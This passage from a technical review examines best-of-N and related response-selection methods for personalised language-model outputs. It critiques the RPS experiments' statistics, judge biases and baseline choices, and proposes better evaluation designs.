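| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
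| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. But selecting by the penalty alone, which means returning the most typical-looking response, worked even better on the two tasks that the network had not trained on, so using the reward model evidently made the selections worse on those tasks.

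This success would not carry over to a user with unusual tastes. The most typical response is often the right one for a mathematics question, but it is the one that such a user is trying to avoid. A penalty on atypical responses would lower the scores of an idiom-free page or a one-line answer because the generator rarely writes them. One possible fix is to train the network on responses that the user has accepted, or on responses written from prompts that state the preference, so that "typical" means typical for this user. Yu and colleagues did not test this.

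### Giving some prompts more draws

When $p$ differs from prompt to prompt, a fixed pool size gives some prompts too many draws and others too few. Suppose $p$ is 50% for one prompt and 5% for another, and we can make 20draws in total. With ten draws each, an average of 1.40 of the two prompts would get at least one suitable response. With five draws for the first and 15 for the second, the average would rise to 1.51.

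If each draw for a prompt succeeds with probability $p$, then after $N$ draws, one more increases the chance of at least one success by $p(1-p)^N$. To maximize the total number of prompts that succeed, each draw should go to the prompt for which this increase is largest. The first draws go to easy prompts, and the rest go to harder ones once further draws on the easy prompts add little. A prompt with a $p$ of 0.1% should get almost no draws, because they would add more successes on other prompts. This policy doesn't make sense for a user whose prompts are all that hard.

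*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) allocates draws by the scorer's ratings, so it doesn't need a definition of "suitable". It first draws a few responses to every prompt in a batch and uses their ratings to estimate how the scores for each prompt are distributed. It then divides the remaining draws among the prompts according to these estimates. Using only two stages keeps the wait short, because the system can generate all the responses within a stage in parallel.

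In tests on 12 pairings of a language model with a reward model, with 50 batches of prompts for each, this allocation beat dividing the same budget equally. It was also competitive with dividing a 20% larger budget equally, and it improved as the batches grew. It can therefore save up to about a sixth of the draws, but only for a service that processes many prompts together, rather than answering a single person as each question arrives.

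Raman and colleagues used prompts from AlpacaEval and two collections about helpful and harmless responses, with general reward models and no unusual preferences. A developer could use the method with target scores instead. But a wide spread of scores can come from the scorer's errors as well as from real differences between responses. The method would then give extra draws to the prompts where the scorer is least reliable, and extra draws make those errors worse.

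### Stopping weak candidates early

Best-of-N pays for every response in full, although some look unpromising after a paragraph. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, use the scorer to drop these while the generator is still writing:

1. Start as many responses as the GPU's memory can hold at first, possibly thousands.
2. Continue all of them until the memory is nearly full, which happens because each response takes up more of it as it grows.
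3. Score the unfinished responses and stop a fixed fraction with the lowest ratings.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every remaining response is complete, then return the one with the highest score.

The method works if ratings of unfinished responses predict the final ones. Sun and colleagues checked this on an example by rating 1,000 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 256 tokens and again at the end. The two ratings were clearly correlated. Stopping every response that rated below the eventual winner at 256 tokens would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens without changing the result. Saving that much requires hindsight, because a real system doesn't know which response will win.

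Sun and colleagues report that on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match the reward that speculative rejection achieved on one GPU in a similar time. This saving applies to very large pools of candidates. Five candidates fit easily in a GPU's memory, so the algorithm as described would never stop any of them early.

A developer can apply the same idea to smaller pools by choosing fixed checkpoints. Suppose the system starts 16 responses of 400 tokens each, then stops half of them after 100 tokens and half of the rest after 200. It generates 3,200 tokens instead of 6,400, but scores responses 28 times instead of 16. At the illustrative prices used earlier, and if every scoring is charged at full price, the cost per query falls from 3.5 cents to 2.2. With a judge that costs as much as the generator, the cost would rise from 6.4 cents to 7.2.

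Sun and colleagues optimised general reward models and did not test unusual preferences. Whether early stopping suits a preference depends on how soon the preference shows in the text. Formality and tone are usually clear from the first sentences, but the first 100 tokens of a short answer can look just like those of a long one, and an idiom may not appear until the last line. Reward models also learn mostly from complete responses, so an unfinished answer may get a low rating for helpfulness only because the useful part is still to come. *Selective Regenerative Decoding* (2026) notes that speculative rejection discards stopped responses permanently, so a good answer that starts slowly cannot be recovered.

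The developer can easily check for these problems before switching early stopping on. They can take pools of finished responses from the pilot or from past queries, cut each response off at the planned checkpoint, score the fragments against the target preference, and count how often early stopping would have discarded the eventual winner. The saved compute is probably worth it if this happens in one pool out of 20, but not if it happens in half of them, because the system would then be discarding too many of the responses it was built to find.

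## Testing whether the selected answers fit the preference better

The selected response always has the highest target score in its pool, so a high score cannot show that selection helped the user. The scorer may have overrated that response. A test needs a separate judge, preferably the user, to compare the selected response with what the user would have received otherwise. The RPS experiments are an attempt at this comparison for out-of-distribution preferences, and their weaknesses suggest how to design a better test.

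### The RPS experiments

Mao and colleagues tested three seven-billion-parameter models: the DPA model, Zephyr-7B-Beta and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They used 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, 503 from HelpSteer and 518 from HelpSteer2, with eight target preferences from 10° to 45° in steps of 5°. RPS and best-of-5 each generated five candidates per prompt and selected one with the same reward model. Given the target weights and the two selected responses in random order, GPT-4o-mini picked the response that fit the weights better or declared a tie. The 72 combinations of model, dataset and angle produced about 72,500 comparisons.

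They later repeated the judging with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that RPS won.

| Model and dataset | GPT-4o-mini, average | 10° | 45° | Claude, average | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, UltraFeedback | 58.7 | 55.1 | 69.1 | 53.3 | 57.6 |
| DPA, HelpSteer | 58.8 | 56.1 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 52.2 |
| DPA, HelpSteer2 | 59.7 | 54.9 | 68.8 | 54.3 | 60.9 |
| Zephyr, UltraFeedback | 52.1 | 51.5 | 51.7 | 51.0 | 52.5 |
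| Zephyr, HelpSteer | 52.4 | 51.7 | 54.5 | 51.8 | 52.4 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 53.4 | 53.0 | 54.5 | 56.2 | 51.5 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.4 | 51.3 | 50.6 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer | 56.0 | 54.3 | 59.8 | 52.1 | 54.0 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 65.4 | 52.1 | 94.3 | 58.7 | 83.5 |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RPS won more than half of the comparisons in each of the 72 combinations. Its advantage grew with the angle for the DPA model, barely changed for Zephyr, and varied greatly between datasets for Mistral.

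In a smaller study, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged pairs of HelpSteer2 responses at 20° and 45°. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority vote decided the winner. At 20°, RPS won 50.6% of comparisons with the DPA model, 52.9% with Zephyr and 55.6% with Mistral. At 45°, it won 72.1%, 50.4% and 85.5%, respectively.

Mao and colleagues also varied the number of candidates $k$ and the maximum angle between the target and its neighbours, again on HelpSteer2 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. These are average win rates over eight target preferences:

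| Model | $k=3$, 30° | $k=4$, 30° | $k=5$, 30° | $k=5$, 20° | $k=5$, 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 54.3 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 54.8 | 57.9 |
| Zephyr | 49.4 | 49.6 | 53.5 | 48.5 | 50.1 |
| Mistral | 56.4 | 56.2 | 67.3 | 55.7 | 55.9 |

The settings from the main experiment, five candidates and 30°, gave the best result for every model. With any of the other settings, Zephyr's advantage disappeared. Mao and colleagues say they chose 30° after pilot experiments, but they don't say which prompts they used in them. If those prompts overlapped with the test prompts, the main results are probably somewhat too high. A developer should choose such settings on one set of prompts and test them on another.

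### How much of the advantage could be chance

When two methods are equally good, the win rate over $n$ independent comparisons falls within

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

of 50% about 95% of the time. This margin is 4.3 points for the 518 HelpSteer2 prompts, 4.4 for HelpSteer and 2.2 for UltraFeedback. All 24 of the DPA model's results under GPT-4o-mini are above 50% by more than the margin, as are 16 of Mistral's and only five of Zephyr's. Chance alone would produce about two such results in 72.

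The evidence for an advantage is therefore good for the DPA model and mixed for Mistral, while for Zephyr it is weak at any one angle. Averaging Zephyr's results over the eight angles makes the estimate more precise, but less so than using eight times as many prompts would, because every angle uses the same prompts.

The published numbers are also inconsistent. Mistral's average on HelpSteer2 is 67.3% in the text, 65.4% in the summary table, and 68.0% when calculated from the eight individual results. The 67.3% figure appears again in the ablation, which covers preferences 3 to 10, although the paper defines only preferences 1 to 8. For seven of the nine model-dataset pairs, the summary average is 0.4 to 2.6 points lower than the average of the individual results. These errors don't make RPS look better, but they suggest that the tables come from different runs or different versions of the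 analysis.

The win rates also rise more smoothly than expected. On HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, GPT-4o-mini's results increase at every step from 10° to 45° for all three models. Zephyr's eight results on HelpSteer lie within 0.12 points of a straight line, less than one prompt out of 503, whereas independent samples would scatter by about 2.2 points, or 11 prompts. Reusing random seeds could make the results at different angles share most of their random variation, but a line this straight would require them to share nearly all of it. Claude's results for the same model and dataset go up and down between 49.8% and 55.4%. Mao and colleagues don't discuss the smoothness, so the steady rise with angle needs to be repeated independently before anyone relies on it.

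### The 94.3% result

Mistral's result at 45° on HelpSteer2 is far above the rest. With the same preference, the model reached only 59.8% on HelpSteer and 52.4% on UltraFeedback. The abstract gives 69% as the highest win rate on challenging preferences, which leaves out this result and Mistral's 71.3% at 35° and 83.2% at 40°.

A win rate of 94.3% requires a very large difference between the pools. Suppose target scores follow normal distributions with the same spread in both pools, and the judge always agrees with the scorer. The average response from a neighbouring prompt would have to score about 1.5 standard deviations higher than the average from the target prompt. The prompts differ only in two numbers, which Mistral was not trained to interpret.

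Claude (83.5%) and the human workers (85.5%) also strongly preferred the RPS responses, so GPT-4o-mini's bias can't fully explain the result. There may have been a problem with the best-of-5 responses. For example, many of them may have been cut short.

The ablation is another reason for doubt. Changing the maximum angle affects only RPS, so the ablation could have reused the same best-of-5 responses. If those responses were bad, RPS should have beaten them easily at any maximum angle, yet Mistral's average fell to 55.7% at 20° and 55.9% at 40°. If RPS had kept its win rates of 83.2% and 94.3% at the last two targets, these averages would mean it won only about 45% of comparisons at the other six. More likely, the ablation used new responses and the extreme results did not recur. Reading 20 of the original pairs would probably show whether the original best-of-5 responses were bad.

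### What the judges rewarded

Claude's judgments support RPS less strongly than GPT-4o-mini's do. RPS's win rate, averaged over the nine pairs of model and dataset, is 54.0% with Claude as the judge and 56.5% with GPT-4o-mini. For the DPA model on HelpSteer, the win rate under Claude drops from 58.6% at 35° to 51.5% at 40°, while under GPT-4o-mini it rises to 62.8% at 40°. The claim that RPS helps more at larger angles therefore depends partly on the judge.

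GPT-4o-mini is not fully independent of the scorer, because GPT-4, an earlier model from the same company, rated the UltraFeedback responses that helped train the reward model. GPT-4o-mini and the scorer may therefore share biases that a user does not. Claude is a better check in this respect, although all language-model judges may share some biases.

A preference for long answers is one such bias. Wang and colleagues note that people and language models sometimes prefer a longer answer of similar quality, and that AlpacaEval 2.0 adjusts its scores for length because of this. All eight RPS targets reward verbosity, so the target preference and the likely bias both favor longer answers. If RPS tended to return longer responses, it could win because the user wants length or because the judge is biased toward it. Mao and colleagues don't report the lengths, so we can't tell.

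The word "verbosity" also had several meanings in the experiment. The reward model's verbosity output measures how wordy a response is, though Mao and colleagues may have read the overall quality score instead. GPT-4o-mini received the word and its weight without a definition. The human workers' instructions defined verbosity as an appropriate length and level of detail, neither too short nor unnecessarily long. A worker following these instructions could mark down the response that best fits a 45° preference.

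The workers received one cent per comparison, so someone who spent a minute on each would have earned 60 cents an hour. Careless ratings usually move a win rate toward 50%, but workers who only glance at the answers may also favour the longer one. Requiring workers to have a 95% approval rate gives some protection, but the paper mentions no attention checks or measure of how often the three workers agreed.

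Neither judge could check facts. In one of the published wins, the RPS response gives 580,466 as the number of Americans who were homeless on a single night in 2019, and Mao and colleagues praise it for including a specific statistic with a source. But the US housing department published that number for January 2020. A judge without access to sources will often miss an error like this and reward the answer for looking precise, even when instructed to reject wrong answers.

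### Whether a larger angle means a harder preference

All eight targets lie 10° to 45° outside the DPA model's training range of −45° to 0°. Wang and colleagues give the far end of the range as +45° when describing their validation set, but they probably left out a minus sign, since the example in Wang's model card has a negative verbosity weight.

A larger angle puts more weight on verbosity, which could also explain the rise in win rates. RPS candidates probably vary more in length than best-of-5 candidates, and this variation helps more when verbosity has more weight. RPS's advantage could then grow even if the DPA model performed no worse at 45° than at 10°.

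Testing targets on the other side of the training range would distinguish between the two explanations. At −60°, the preference is 15° outside the range, but the user wants shorter responses. If the advantage of RPS depends on distance from the training data, it should also grow from −50° to −60°. The test would need a minimum helpfulness score, because an empty response can get the highest target score at these angles. With weights (0.5, −0.87), a response that scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity has a target score of about −17, while one that scores zero for both gets 0.

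Zephyr and Mistral have no training range of angles. For these models, a request for a short response might be more unusual than a request for a long one, because preference tuning tends to make responses longer. The experiments did not include any requests for short responses.

One can test whether the angle affects a model's responses by drawing one response per prompt at each angle and plotting the average helpfulness and verbosity. If the averages don't change, the weights have no effect on the model's output, and changing the angle only changes how the scorer and judge rate the same kinds of response. The plot would also show whether the model gets worse at large angles. Mao and colleagues infer such a decline from the rising win rates, but a win rate compares two methods, and it can rise while both improve.

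### Benchmarks for personalised responses

The RPS experiments invent their users by choosing angles. Several recent benchmarks start from real people instead.

Ma and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark *Personalized RewardBench* predicts how well it selects responses. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, wrote 16 responses to each question, and each of six reward models selected the one it scored highest. A larger Qwen model then judged the selected responses against the asker's criteria.

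The six reward models' rankings on the benchmark and in this best-of-16 test had a Spearman correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.09 for two earlier personalised benchmarks. With only six models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so this result is weak support for Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark is a faithful predictor. They point out that each accuracy is based on around 1,000 pairs, which makes the accuracies fairly precise but doesn't make up for the small number of models.

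*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-N results for general quality. The two correlations are of different types and were computed on different sets of models, so the gap is only suggestive. Still, a developer who picks a scorer for its accuracy on a personalised benchmark should test it in best-of-N before relying on it.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) test selection directly in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, using nine datasets: three of short texts such as headlines and tweets, three of long answers to questions, and three of explanations for product or restaurant recommendations. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generates 64 candidates from a user's profile. They measure success with ROUGE-L, which scores how much wording a candidate shares, in the same order, with a text the user wrote.

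Each scorer is compared with an *oracle*, which picks the candidate with the highest ROUGE-L and so gets the best score available in the pool. The *headroom* is the oracle's gain over a single response. The best of four general reward models captured at most 23% of the headroom, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets. On long answers, it never did better than taking the first response.

A reward model with eight billion parameters did better on every dataset after training on candidates labelled with ROUGE-L. So did a much smaller network that takes the generator's internal states as input. The candidate pools therefore contained better-matching responses that the general reward models did not pick.

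The headroom probably overstates how much selection could help a user. Even if all 64 candidates suited the user equally well, some would share more words with the user's text by chance, and the oracle would pick one of those. The candidate with the highest ROUGE-L score also scored highest on BLEU, another measure of shared wording, in only 12% to 37% of pools. Although the small network was trained only on ROUGE-L, its choices also scored higher on BLEU than the general reward models' choices, so it had learned more than the quirks of one measure. But both measures reward similar wording, and the study has no human ratings.

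Any test with a trusted judge can usefully include an oracle, which selects the response the judge rates highest in each pool. If the oracle's picks are much better than the scorer's, the scorer needs improving. If even the oracle's picks are poor, the generator needs improving. One judge can pick the responses and another can rate them, so that chance errors in the first judge's ratings don't exaggerate how much better selection could be.

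None of these benchmarks groups users by how unusual their preferences are, so a method could raise the average score by serving typical users better without helping the others. A developer can check for this by ranking users by how often a general reward model disagrees with their choices, then reporting results separately for the quarter with the most disagreement. The ranking and the test should use different choices. Otherwise, random errors in the choices would put some typical users in the unusual group.

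### Choosing the baselines

RPS and best-of-5 both select from five candidates, so comparing them shows whether neighbouring prompts help but not whether selection does. Mao and colleagues include no single response and no retrained model. A fuller test would make these comparisons:

| Comparison | What a win would mean |
|---|---|
| Best-of-5 against one response | Selection helps |
| RPS against best-of-5 | Neighbouring prompts add something |
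| RPS against one response with a clearer prompt | RPS is better than a cheap fix |
| RPS against one response from a retrained model | Retraining isn't necessary for quality |
| Target user's scorer against another user's scorer, same pool | The gain is personal |

The last comparison, with responses selected for somebody else, is needed because selection can raise general quality without fitting the user's preference any better. If the user likes those responses just as much, the system doesn't need the user's preference.

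Methods should also get the same amount of compute, including what they use for scoring. Ma, Zhang and Zhao found that scoring a pool with an eight-billion-parameter reward model took about as much compute as generating it. A method that scores 16 candidates should therefore be compared with a baseline that uses just as much compute in total, even if the baseline uses the extra compute to generate more responses. For the retrained model, the developer should report the training compute separately.

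### Collecting the judgements

The best judges of whether an answer fits a preference are the users who hold that preference. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked language models separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous responses. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was only 0.04 when the rankings were based on the Bradley-Terry formula, but 0.43 with Elo ratings, a method borrowed from chess. Such a large gap between the two methods suggests that many of the individual rankings are noisy, so users probably disagree less than the 0.04 figure implies. Even if the correlation were 0.43, the average user's judgment would be a poor substitute for a particular user's.

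A practical procedure is:

1. Write down the preference, the prompts, the methods and the main comparison before generating anything.
2. Generate the responses and remove any sign of which method produced them.
3. Show each user pairs of responses to their own prompts, in random order. Let them answer "first", "second", "equally good" or "neither is acceptable".
4. Have a language-model judge compare the same pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time. Count a changed verdict as a tie.
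5. Measure how often the judge agrees with the users. If the agreement is good, use the judge for additional prompts.

The judge should come from a different developer than the scorer, and their training data should overlap as little as possible. The judge should also receive the user's criteria in plain words. For example, "prefers answers of at least a page, provided that every paragraph adds information" is clearer than "verbosity = 0.71".

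The developer should measure how often the judge agrees with people on pairs of responses that both won their pools, because high agreement on easier pairs is not enough. Ma and colleagues report that their judge agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the pairs in *Personalized RewardBench*, and on 99.7% when ties were excluded. But one response in each of those pairs followed the user's criteria and the other was written to avoid them. Two responses that both won their pools will usually be much closer.

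### Ties and length

How ties are counted can change the apparent result. Suppose RPS wins 220 of 500 comparisons, loses 180 and ties 100. Its win rate is 44% if ties count as failures, 54% if each tie counts as half a win, and 55% if ties are excluded. A rate of 50% means no difference only under the last two methods. Mao and colleagues allowed ties but don't state how they counted them, or how they scored a comparison when one worker chose each response and the third chose a tie. Reporting the number of wins, losses and ties lets readers calculate any of these rates.

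Length needs different treatment depending on the preference. For the English learner who wants no idioms, length is a distraction, and we can estimate the win rate at equal length by fitting

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\Delta$$

where $p$ is the probability that the selected response wins and $\Delta$ is the difference in log length between the two responses. With $\Delta$ at zero, the win rate is $1/(1+e^{-a})$. If $a$ is 0.2, for instance, the method would win 55% of comparisons between equally long responses.

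This adjustment would be wrong for a user who wants long answers, because it would remove part of what the user asked for. A better check is a baseline that returns the longest of five candidates. If RPS doesn't beat it, the reward model and the neighbouring prompts add nothing beyond what a word count provides. The developer can also ask the judge to compare the same pairs for a user who wants brevity. If the judge still favours the longer responses, its choices don't reflect the preference.

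### How many comparisons to collect

A small advantage takes many comparisons to detect. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference from 50%, using the usual 5% threshold:

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 53% | 2,200 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

With 518 prompts, a method whose true win rate is 53% has only a 28% chance of producing a significant result. Zephyr's win rates on HelpSteer2 were all between 53.0% and 54.5%, so 518 prompts were too few to test each angle reliably on its own.

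These numbers refer to comparisons with a winner. If a fifth of the comparisons end in ties and the analysis leaves them out, finding a true win rate of 53% takes about 2,750 comparisons. The numbers also assume independent results. Judgements from one person tend to resemble one another, so $n$ comparisons, with $m$ from each user, are worth only about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two results from the same user. If 44 users each make 50 comparisons and $\rho$ is 0.05, their 2,200 judgements are worth about 640. Recruiting more users would help more than asking each one for more judgements. The same applies to prompts, so testing one prompt at eight angles is no substitute for testing eight prompts.

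A system built for one person can't collect thousands of judgements, but fifty comparisons are enough to detect a win rate of 70%. A much smaller improvement may not justify generating five responses each time. The result will apply only to that person and to the kinds of prompt in the test.
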